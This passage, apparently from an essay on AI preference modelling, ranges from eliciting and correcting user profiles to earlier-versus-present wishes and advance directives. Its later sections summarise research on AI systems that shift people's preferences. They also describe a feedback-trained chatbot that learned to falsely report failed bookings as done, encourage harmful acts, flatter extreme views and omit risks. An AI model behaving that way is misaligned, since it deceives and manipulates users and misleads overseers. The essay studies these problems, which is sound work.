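| No nut allergy | 1% | 500 | 5 | Yes |

The entry most likely to be wrong is also the least worth asking about. But most of the burden of a question comes from the interruption. Once Rosa is talking to the robot about pictures, another question may add a burden of only 0.2, so even the soup is worth asking about. A short conversation once a week is therefore better than four separate interruptions.

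The rule assumes that her answer is right. If she gives an answer other than her usual one 8% of the time, following her answer leaves an expected loss of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6. Adding the interruption brings the total to 2.6, which is worse than not asking. At these values, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than 5% of her answers are wrong. Such errors don't matter for tonight's call, where her answer is the decision, but they do matter for a standing permission. Before changing a standing permission, the robot could ask again on another day, or describe a particular picture and ask whether it should have sent that one.

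The robot also has to estimate the chance that an entry is wrong. It can base its first estimate on the record's age and raise it after a run of surprises. It can then check its estimates against what it later learns. Of 50 entries that it considers 90% certain, about 45 should turn out to be right, and fewer than 41 would suggest overconfidence. For this check, the robot must sometimes ask about entries it has little doubt about, because it won't discover the errors in them if it asks only when it is unsure.

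### Questions that change the answer

Asking a question can change what a person wants or does. Morwitz and colleagues (1993) found that households became more likely to buy a car after a survey asked whether they intended to. If the robot keeps asking Rosa whether she is lonely in the evenings, she may start to wonder whether she is.

Armstrong proposes estimating people's preferences from their first reactions to brief hypothetical questions. The questions are short, and only the reaction to the first one in a given period counts, so the system has less opportunity to steer the person through a series of leading questions. He also wants to include issues that the person has never considered, since her everyday choices contain no evidence about them. But she is also most likely to make up an answer on the spot about these issues and then defend it to stay consistent, so a preference recorded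 this way may look stable only because someone asked about it.

The robot can limit the damage from its questions by wording them neutrally, storing the exact wording, and not asking about some subjects. If Rosa's behaviour changes soon after questions about the evenings, but not in areas the robot never asked about, the questions are a plausible cause. Evidence from one person will seldom be conclusive.

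### Complaints as feedback

People often find it easier to object to what a robot has done than to describe what they want. In *Preference Adaptation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed a robot that learns from objections. It carries things around a house and chooses its route by weighing safety, speed and privacy. When the user complains about a place on the route, the robot searches for the smallest change in its weights that would produce a route avoiding that place. The weights vary in steps of 0.05, so there are 171 combinations to search.

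In tests of the method, simulated users complained at the first point where the robot left their preferred route. In one test, the first update made the route worse for 14 of the 171 possible starting weights. After three updates, none of the routes was worse than at the start. Progress was quicker when the user could also make a rough statement, such as "privacy is much more important than safety."

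A user can stop complaining before the robot's weights are right. One simulated user gave safety, speed and privacy weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while the robot started with 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. After three complaints, the robot's weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It now took the route the user wanted, so the user had nothing left to object to, although the robot still gave privacy three times as much weight as the user did. If someone moved the furniture, the robot might again choose a route the user didn't want.

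Real people are also more patient than these simulated ones, so their silence is weak evidence of satisfaction. Suppose an entry has an even chance of being wrong, and Rosa objects to one wrong action in five. After ten actions without a complaint, the chance that the entry is wrong falls to about 10%. If she objects to only one in twenty, the chance is still 37%. Her silence about things she can't observe, such as a call that never came through, is no evidence either way.

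A complaint may mean that the robot failed to follow a correct model, that the model is wrong, or that Rosa is having a bad day. The robot should find out which before it changes any weights. Microsoft's design guidelines recommend immediately showing users how their actions will affect the system's future behaviour. The robot might reply, "I'll stay out of the study from now on," which lets Rosa explain that she meant only this afternoon.

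### Profiles that people can correct

An explicit model lets Rosa check the entries herself. The smart home that would not evacuate shows why a list of rules isn't enough for this. A useful profile would show each entry with its source, its date and an example of what the robot will do because of it.

Rosa's approval of her profile is still limited evidence. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality description, telling each that it was written for them individually. On average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Rosa might likewise agree that she "values her privacy but enjoys company", which is true of almost everyone. A better test would be to show her both her own profile and that of someone similar, and see whether she can tell which is hers. If she can't, the profile is too vague to be worth keeping. People may also confirm preferences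 that the system itself gave them, and reading the profile won't reveal that.

People in the European Union have a legal right to correct their profiles. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". A person can see the data an organisation holds about her, have errors corrected without undue delay, and add what is missing. The organisation normally has a month to respond. While it checks a disputed entry, she can insist that it stop using the entry for most purposes. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities extend the right of correction to profiles as well as the data behind them.

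In law, whether data are accurate depends on their purpose, not on how often they lead to correct predictions. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's examination answers are personal data, but that he can't use the right of correction to improve them afterwards, because wrong answers are an accurate record of what he knew. By the same reasoning, "wanted fish on Fridays in May" may be an accurate record of the past but an inaccurate basis for this week's order. An estimate that Rosa prefers soup with a probability of 88% is harder to dispute, since it isn't refuted if she chooses fish one evening. For an implicit model, it isn't even clear what anyone would correct.

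The regulation exempts purely household activities by private individuals, but generally not the company that processes the data for them. It protects everyone the data describe, whether or not they are customers. The carer can therefore demand that the company correct the entry about her and the pictures. But first she has to learn that the entry exists, and the company needs a way to show it to her without revealing Rosa's entry.

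## Whether to serve earlier, present or later preferences

In January, Rosa asks her robot to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, however much she insists. In March, she asks it to order fish and chips. The robot has recorded both requests accurately, so its model of her is up to date, but it still has to choose between them. Rosa meant the January request to override later ones like this. If the robot let newer statements replace older ones in its memory, it would order the fish and chips and defeat the purpose of the January request.

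There are at least five answers. The robot could follow what Rosa wants now, what she committed herself to earlier, what she will later approve of, a weighted combination of her wishes at different times, or what she would want if she knew more.

### Present wishes

The case for ordering the fish and chips is that Rosa is an adult, she is the one who will eat them, and old wishes seem to stop mattering when people give them up. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit recalled that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to. He did lose the wish, and thought that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about. The University of Oxford's *Past desires and well being* similarly argues that satisfying a wish someone has lost does not add to her well-being.

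*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) argues against ignoring every past wish. In one example, Blandine spends years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with her friends to practise and study. She then loses interest in music and wants to study physics, at a university that offered her a place because of that work. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother did hard manual work and put her own interests aside for the family's education. Roshni could reasonably let her grandmother's wishes tip a close decision about going to university, so Blandine could reasonably give some weight to her own earlier wishes. Similarly, if two months without salty food have lowered Rosa's blood pressure, she is benefiting from a sacrifice she made under the January rule.

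Blandine gave up her wish and Roshni's grandmother never did, which weakens the comparison. Pettigrew replies that a person is a series of selves, and that each of Blandine's past selves ceased to exist with its wishes intact. Someone who thinks of Blandine as one person can answer that she is free to release herself from her own plans.

A commitment like Rosa's is the hardest case for the present-wishes view. If only present wishes count, her January request no longer counts just when she needs it, and nobody can ask a robot for help against temptation. What she requests when tempted may also misrepresent what she values at that moment. Pettigrew argues that temptation usually leaves a person's values unchanged but interferes with how she acts on them, which is why she feels torn. If that is happening to Rosa, ordering the fish and chips would go against her present values as well as her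 earlier ones.

### Earlier commitments

Parfit also described a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to do so even if he begs her. In middle age he does beg her, but many people feel that she should keep her promise to the young man. Parfit's explanation is that being the same person who received a promise is not enough to release someone from it, and that one must also be closely connected to that earlier self in memory, belief and character.

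But people can make commitments before they know enough to make them. The philosopher Richard Hare wanted to be an engine driver as a small boy. If a robot had recorded a binding promise from him at six to become one, it would be absurd to enforce the promise when he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature.

Two of Pettigrew's cases show what to look for. Bill, a lifelong atheist, values facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, finds God during several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, when she expects to live for many more years. On the way home she has a car accident, and in hospital she asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill is probably giving in to temptation, whereas Brenda has really changed. An earlier instruction to keep priests away should not bind her.

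The robot cannot tell from Rosa's tone of voice whether she is giving in to temptation. Agreeing on a procedure in January would be safer. For example, Rosa could cancel the rule at any breakfast, and the change would take effect the next day. An urge at eight in the evening would then rarely override the rule, while if she really changed her mind, she would have to wait one day. The robot should also do no more than decline to place the order. If Rosa phones the shop herself, the January request gives the robot no authority to stop her.

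### Later approval

Rosa might well be glad on Saturday that the robot refused on Friday. People often justify pushing a friend to go for a run by saying the friend will be glad afterwards. By the same reasoning, following the January rule can serve Rosa's later preferences as well as her earlier ones.

Relying on a person's later approval fails when the choice itself produces that approval. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a child and has a virus. A child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child she conceives in three months will face no such risk. She should clearly wait, even though if she doesn't, she will love the child she has and be glad she had that one rather than another. Other choices guarantee regret whichever option the person takes. Cheragh knows that if she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise until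 it disappoints her, and that if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

According to Pettigrew, a person should compare how much she would value each outcome in the life where it happens, rather than imagine one future and ask which option she will prefer from there. Deborah would love either child equally, so her later values are tied and her present preference for waiting decides the matter.

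Rosa's approval is open to the same doubt, because she may end up thanking the robot for either choice. She may lose her taste for salt after a year of refusals, or come to look forward to Fridays after a year of weekly fish and chips. A forecast of her approval is useful only where the robot's choice will have little effect on it, as with a single Saturday morning.

### A weighted combination of selves

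Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a kind of committee, made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision on behalf of all of them, using a weighted average of their values:

value of an option = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each u is the value one of the person's selves gives to the option, and each w is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. If the person is unsure what will happen or what she will come to value, she averages over the possibilities using her present beliefs.

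Suppose fish and chips, compared with her usual soup, is worth −4 to January's Rosa, +6 to Rosa tonight and −2 to Rosa next month. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is +1.6 and the robot places the order. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the total is −0.2 and it refuses. The outcome depends on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on them. He suggests giving more weight to selves that are closely connected to the present one through shared values, shared memories and beliefs, or sacrifices that benefit it. He doesn't require equal weights, because they could leave someone alienated from her own decisions.

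The formula also needs a common scale for how strongly the different selves want things. Rosa's choices don't reliably show how strong her wishes are even at one time, and comparing their strength in January with their strength next year is harder still.

A more serious objection comes from one of Pettigrew's own examples. A laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. With the first, the diner takes a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then she gets the sorbet. With the second, she takes a pill that makes her hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then she gets the ice cream. She will prefer chocolate either way, but she should obviously choose the first menu, because she will love what she gets.

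That is good advice for someone choosing her own pill. But a robot that applied the formula to Rosa without asking her could conclude that it should make her easier to please, for instance by getting her used to evenings without visitors. The formula measures only how well the wishes she ends up with are satisfied, so a separate limit is needed on how anyone may bring those wishes about.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises another difficulty. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they value. Before such an experience, people can't know how much their future selves will value it. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what that life is like. Pettigrew replies that they can list the values they might come to have, use other people's experience to estimate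 how likely each is, and average over them. Paul answers that relying on statistics about other people makes the decision less authentically their own.

Suppose Rosa is considering sheltered housing, and eight in ten residents with similar backgrounds say after a year that they prefer it. This figure is useful, so the robot should tell her about it. But she can't learn from the figure whether she wants to become someone who prefers sheltered housing, which is a reason to leave the decision with her.

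### Better-informed wishes

Suppose Rosa asks for fish and chips because she wrongly believes her doctor has lifted the limit on salt. In Parfit's (2001) terms, facts give people reasons, while the rationality of what they want depends on their beliefs. Rosa's request is rational, but she may have most reason to eat something else. The fifth answer is to follow the wish she would have if she knew the facts.

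This works well for a single false belief, because the robot can tell Rosa the fact and let her choose again. It works badly when she lacks a lot of knowledge. A Rosa who vividly understood every illness she might get and every life she might have led would be so unlike the real one that her taste in food would be a poor guide for the real Rosa. Sobel (1994) objected that nobody could hold all that knowledge in a single point of view, partly because living one kind of life changes how a person judges the others. The approach is also politically dangerous, because Rosa can't contradict a robot that claims to know what a wiser version of her would want, as she could if it claimed to know what she wants now.

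### Dementia and advance directives

In an advance directive, a person states which treatments she would accept or refuse if she could no longer decide. If she develops dementia, a conflict between her earlier and present wishes is especially hard to resolve, because she can no longer reconsider the directive.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. She turned the pages of mystery novels without following them, enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and struck the medical student who visited her as remarkably happy. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if she caught pneumonia and had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment for any serious illness besides Alzheimer's.

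He argued that they should follow the directive. People have experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, and critical interests, which concern whether their life as a whole goes as they think it should. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so her present contentment isn't a new decision. The last decision she made while she could still stands, and overriding it would impose an ending she thought would spoil her life.

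Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take each day as it comes and don't see their lives as a story that needs the right ending. People who sign directives often know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they cannot revise the directives once it has advanced. If the directive is followed, a patient who enjoys her days would lose them. Dresser also questioned whether the earlier Margo had the right to decide for someone who remembers so little of her and shares so few of her concerns.

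The five answers divide on the pneumonia:

| Answer | Should doctors treat Margo? |
|---|---|
| Present wishes | Yes, if her behaviour shows that she enjoys her life |
| Earlier commitments | No |
| Later approval | Yes, though only treatment would leave anyone to approve |
| Weighted combination | Depends on the weight of a past self to whom she has little connection |
| Better-informed wishes | Unclear, because the earlier Margo might have signed something else had she foreseen her contentment |

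Dworkin's argument seems strongest for patients who no longer experience anything, since following the directive then takes nothing from them. Dresser's argument seems stronger for Margo, at least when the treatment is a course of antibiotics. If the treatment were months of painful surgery that she couldn't understand, her present interests might also favor following the directive.

The law doesn't always make advance directives binding. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) recounts that in the United States, court cases helped to secure the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, and a 1990 act requires that patients be told about directives. Sim, Foong and colleagues explain in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) that doctors in their country must consider the patient's best interests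 when they decide about resuscitation, but don't have to follow a care plan or an appointed proxy.

### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often fail to foresee their actual situation, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*. A relative then usually has to decide as the patient would have, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual estimate of what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that this choice is the right one to follow. Better predictions help only with the factual estimate.

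Relatives are not very good at predicting patients' treatment choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which relatives and patients answered the same hypothetical questions about treatment. Their answers agreed 68% of the time, ranging from about 58% to 70% depending on the scenario, according to Pallimed's summary, *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006). Relatives chosen by the patients did no better than those the law would have appointed. Rosa's daughter might therefore get one in three such decisions wrong.

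*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical alternative that Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014. Large surveys would record people's characteristics, attitudes and treatment preferences, and a model would use the answers of similar people to estimate what a given patient would want. Critics objected that a prediction based on age or religion doesn't respect the individual. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed training a language model on the patient's own data, which could include interviews, questionnaires, health records and emails.

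*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to several objections. Starke and Jox warned that the model might fall back on the majority view in its original training data while sounding like the patient. Others pointed out that people present an edited version of themselves on social media. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a predictor should clearly outperform relatives before anyone uses it to challenge them. Earp and colleagues answer that the predictor should be compared with the present situation, in which relatives are often wrong and some patients have nobody to speak for them. They want doctors and relatives to treat the prediction as one source of information among several.

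One objection would apply even if predictions were perfectly accurate. A conference abstract from the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) argues that autonomy also matters because it allows people to live with integrity, by working out for themselves which of their preferences to live by. A correct prediction gives patients the treatment they prefer without their doing that work. Dworkin's account of autonomy leads to a similar worry. The objection seems less pressing when the alternative is a relative's guess, because the patient hasn't done the work in that case either.

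Despite his doubts, Starke went on to build an early version with colleagues. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation after cardiac arrest. They trained one model on demographic facts, one on data likely to appear in health records, and one on richer personal information. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. The comparison with partners is more informative than a comparison with the 68% from 2006, because that figure came from different questions. Still, the 70.6% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people gave the most common answer.

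Language models have had mixed results in predicting people's choices. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that examples of a person's own decisions hardly improved language models' predictions of that person's choices between kidney patients. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy, so the examples did contain useful information.

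NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, which also shows the values behind each suggestion. If participants saw the suggestions before answering, this agreement is weaker evidence than correctly predicting their answers would be. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their proposal.

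All these tests used people who could still speak for themselves. For a patient who can't, there may be no way to check the prediction. She may never recover, and if she does, the illness may have changed what she wants. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also distinguishes a patient's wishes about a future condition from the wishes of the person she will be when she is in it. Designing a predictor to estimate what she wanted when she was last able to decide assumes, without argument, Dworkin's view that her earlier wishes should take priority. Reviews also disagree about how stable such wishes are.

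A predictor may be most useful for filling in a draft directive while the person can still correct it, as Ballantyne and Style suggested. Rosa could read the draft, change what is wrong, and add how far she wants it to bind her if she later seems happy.

### Legitimate change and wishes about change

The way Rosa's preferences change may affect how much authority the new ones have. Nora Ammann (2023), in her series of posts *The Value Change Problem*, considers a change illegitimate if the process damages a person's ability to intervene in it. Suppose Rosa joins a choir, grumbles for a month and comes to love it. She could have left at any rehearsal. If the robot instead turned away invitations until she stopped missing company, she couldn't object, because she didn't know it was happening.

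This test works better for judging what a system may do than for deciding which wishes it should serve. A stroke or a bereavement can change what Rosa wants without giving her any say, yet it would be cruel to ignore her new wishes because of where they came from. Even a preference that the robot wrongly caused may now matter to her, so the robot should stop the influence but not automatically restore its old record of what she wanted.

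The test also doesn't settle borderline cases. Friends and advertisers change people's tastes all the time, and few people notice each step. Unlike them, a household robot can watch Rosa all day and repeat whatever changes her tastes.

Rosa may have her own views about such changes. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. His friend Gail strikes the balance he admires, and he expects to become more like her if he spends more time with her. An evening with Gail may seem like a waste of time to him now, but it would serve his wish to change what he values. Rosa might similarly tell the robot to encourage her if she stops wanting to go out, but to leave her alone if she stops liking soup.

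Pettigrew nevertheless rejects letting such higher-order wishes settle everything, because they could always override what a person actually values. They can also change, or come from guilt. Rosa's January rule was such a wish, and by March she may think she was being silly. Higher-order wishes are most useful as instructions about procedure. An entry could record who may change it, how long a change must last before it counts, and whom to consult if Rosa can't decide.

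### Fixed and moving targets

An instruction to do what people want is ambiguous. Similarly, someone in a café who asks for "what Rosa's having" may mean the soup Rosa has ordered, or whatever Rosa ends up with, even if she changes her order. A statically aligned system pursues the particular things people wanted when its developers trained it, while a dynamically aligned system pursues whatever people currently want, even as that changes.

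The main argument for dynamic systems is that people's values can improve. A system fixed to the prevailing views of 1950 on who may vote, marry or work would now be applying many views that most of its users reject. A dynamic system also has a built-in reason to accept correction, which developers would have to add to a static one.

A static aim is attractive when a request to change it is more likely to come from an attacker than from someone with a good reason, as with a system that warns people away from buried nuclear waste. But even there, future people might need to change the language of the warning or let engineers in. Static systems can also work with less information about people, since dynamic ones have to keep observing or asking them, which somewhat reduces their privacy.

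Both static and dynamic systems could benefit from influencing people. A static system would do better if Rosa's wishes didn't change, and a dynamic one would do better if they became easier to satisfy. Choosing a dynamic system also doesn't settle the argument about the fish and chips, because someone must still decide whether "whatever Rosa wants" means her wish tonight, her wish in January or some combination of them.

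A household robot should let Rosa's preferences change freely, but the rules for changing them should change slowly. Her taste in dinners can change in an evening. The rule that the robot may not steer her, and the rule about who speaks for her when she can't, should change only after she has had time to think, and with someone other than the robot present.

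## When the system changes the person it models

Suppose Rosa likes her daughter's evening calls and her audiobooks equally when the robot arrives. In the first week, she happens to choose an audiobook on four evenings and a call on three. The robot infers that she prefers audiobooks and suggests one every evening. People often grow fond of what they are used to, so suppose each month of suggestions raises her chance of choosing an audiobook by five percentage points. After six months, she chooses an audiobook 80% of the time, and the robot's model predicts her choices well, even though it began as little more than a guess.

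If Rosa had happened to choose four calls and three audiobooks, the robot would have suggested calls, and after six months she would have chosen a call 80% of the time. Either model would have become accurate, because the robot acts on its model, Rosa adapts, and her adapted behaviour then counts as evidence for the model. Testing the model on choices that were not used to build it would not expose the problem, because Rosa makes those choices after months of suggestions. This model is harder to object to than the one that blamed Greek food for late deliveries, because that one stayed wrong and this one becomes right.

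So far the robot gains nothing by changing Rosa, but it could if it planned ahead and were rewarded for satisfying her requests. An audiobook is always available, while her daughter often works late. Rosa would be easier to satisfy if she preferred audiobooks, so a robot that looks far enough ahead has a reason to make her prefer them.

### A reward function that can change

Planning problems in machine learning usually take the form of a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a parameter θ that determines which reward function the person currently has. It stands for her "cognitive state", meaning anything in her that affects how she rates events, including her preferences, beliefs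 and moods. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to θ′, given the current s and θ and the system's action a. In Rosa's case, s might include whether her daughter is free to talk, θ might include how much Rosa enjoys calls, and a might be suggesting an audiobook. That suggestion can affect both what she does tonight and what she will want next month.

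In an ordinary decision process each event has one rating, but here it has one for every θ, and the ratings can conflict. Rosa today might be appalled by a life in which she hardly speaks to her daughter, yet she would be content if she were living it. Somebody therefore has to decide which ratings count at each step before anyone can say which behaviour is best, unless one course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

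Carroll and colleagues compare how θ develops when the system acts with how it would develop if the system did nothing. If the two differ, the system has influenced the person, whether or not its designers intended this. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every course of action that maximises the objective influences her.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Before exposure, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state.

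Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he feels them at each moment:

| Number of steps | Never show them | Show them every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, exposing Bob scores higher. His original objection counts only once, because the first step changes his preferences. A stronger objection only delays the result. If he rated the first exposure at −1,000, exposing him would still score higher from the thirteenth step.

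Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average rating is higher after the change than the best possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change her.

Accepting the result, and saying that Bob is better off as a satisfied conspiracy theorist, assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale and that their ratings can be added up over time, which philosophers dispute. Another reply is that if the original Bob objected to losing his whole future, his −100 should grow with the number of steps. But then the converted Bob could raise his own ratings to protect his way of life, and neither would have a reason to stop raising his ratings.

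The same numbers apply to Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone. She rates a nudge to exercise at −100. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic, rates further nudges at 100, and wants them even for times when she will be tired. Many people who would condemn the system in Bob's case would hesitate in Diana's. Since the states, actions and ratings are identical, no formula that uses only these can treat the two cases differently. The cases differ in other facts, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true and whether Diana asked for a trainer. An explicit preference model can at least store such information next to the ratings.

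### Locking in the first preferences

An obvious fix is static alignment, which uses Bob's initial preferences as the target. The system then gains nothing by changing Bob's preferences to win his approval. Developers do something similar when they train a reward model once and then train a system to score well on it.

If Bob starts out unconvinced, this works, and the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest on his own, it will try to revive that interest, because it still uses the ratings he gave at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

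Regular retraining may not help, because the system also influences the preferences that retraining measures. Suppose, in a slower version of the example, that a convinced Bob has a 5% chance of losing interest each week. Without the system, he would have only about a 7% chance of staying convinced for the whole year. If the system wins him back within a week each time, he is convinced about 95% of the time. Yearly retraining would therefore nearly always find that Bob says he wants more conspiracy theories, and the system would learn the same preferences again. Asking him after a few months without the system would work better, but someone would have to arrange that break.

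An assistant that judges its actions by a person's initial preferences can even drive the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit's youthful wish to be a poet, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, although it would not make him happy. His assistant can push him to become a poet. Once he is one, he hates the life and rates each step of it at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still acts on his original ambition. Carroll and colleagues point out that the later ratings in such examples can be set as low as one likes.

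### Eight objectives

They compare eight ways of deciding whose ratings count. The third column shows the recommendation each one produces for Bob before he has seen any conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Expose him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Expose him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
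| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Locks in first preferences, and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Still makes Derek miserable, and rules out improving on what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |
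| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Permits influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change her |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version she could become | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

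Final reward is even worse for Bob than real-time reward. A single step is enough to justify exposing him, because he judges the exposure after it has converted him. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. The training rewards anything that wins the reader over, including flattery and the omission of awkward facts. In Rosa's home, a robot trained on final reward might soothe her worries about salt instead of helping her keep her January rule, and she might end up perfectly content.

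The paper proposes ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency combined with unambiguous desirability). A policy passes if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Fixing Rosa's dripping tap would probably pass, but ordering her fish might not if she could come to hate it. For Bob, exposure fails because his original self rates it below doing nothing, so the system can only leave him alone.

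The test is not always that strict, and it can also allow influence that looks wrong. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie rates the extra water as an improvement, so under ParetoUD the system should make him more anxious. The anxiety doesn't affect the result because each version of him has a fixed level of it and compares both options at that level. Carroll and colleagues consider this outcome hard to assess. The example suggests that a person should also be able to rate the change in herself, which they say their formalism cannot yet express directly.

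All of these difficulties arise even though the paper assumes that the system has complete information about the person's possible reward functions and how its actions change them. A real robot would have to estimate both.

### Short and long planning

Bob was safe for the first two steps, which suggests limiting how far ahead a system plans. This removes influence that takes a long time to achieve or to produce a reward, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. Suppose an honest headline is worth 5 to a reader and a misleading one 8, but after a misleading one she trusts the service less and gets only 1 from whatever it shows her next. A system that looks one step ahead chooses the misleading headline. A system that looks two steps ahead compares 8 + 1 = 9 with at least 5 + 5 = 10 and chooses the honest one. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's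 reasons for trying longer planning.

With these numbers, a system that always looks exactly two steps ahead would avoid both the misleading headline and Bob's conversion, but only by luck. Each kind of influence benefits the system only at certain planning lengths, so a designer who lengthens the plan to get rid of clickbait may make it long enough for the system to find ways to make people addicted. Short planning also rules out good influence. A robot that looks only one evening ahead would never encourage Rosa through the first dull weeks of a choir she might come to love.

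### Evidence from simulations

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), tested recommenders on simulated users. These users chose items by the noisy-choice model, and their preferences drifted towards whatever was convenient to like, given what they expected to see. Users with some preferences chose more consistently, which made them more profitable to serve, so a recommender could gain by shifting users towards those preferences.

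The researchers scored the items that users picked in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random. Two of the recommenders maximised only the first score. The other two maximised all three with equal weight, which penalises changes in preference.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
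|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender scored best when judged by users' current preferences, but it drove nearly all users' preferences into one region. Judged by their initial preferences, the items they now enjoyed had about zero value. The recommender that planned only one step ahead pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

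The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, yet for the long-term recommender it was about 30%. That might be acceptable to Rosa, but a company that earns money from engagement would notice it. The study also can't establish how common such shifts are in real services, because the researchers set up the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users.

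Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test with a chatbot. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, and trained it further on positive and negative ratings from users played by other language models. They repeatedly collected rated conversations and trained the chatbot to produce more of what the users had liked, until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four settings.

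Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, users gave bad ratings if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. In the third setting, it learned to agree with extreme political views. In the fourth, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it.

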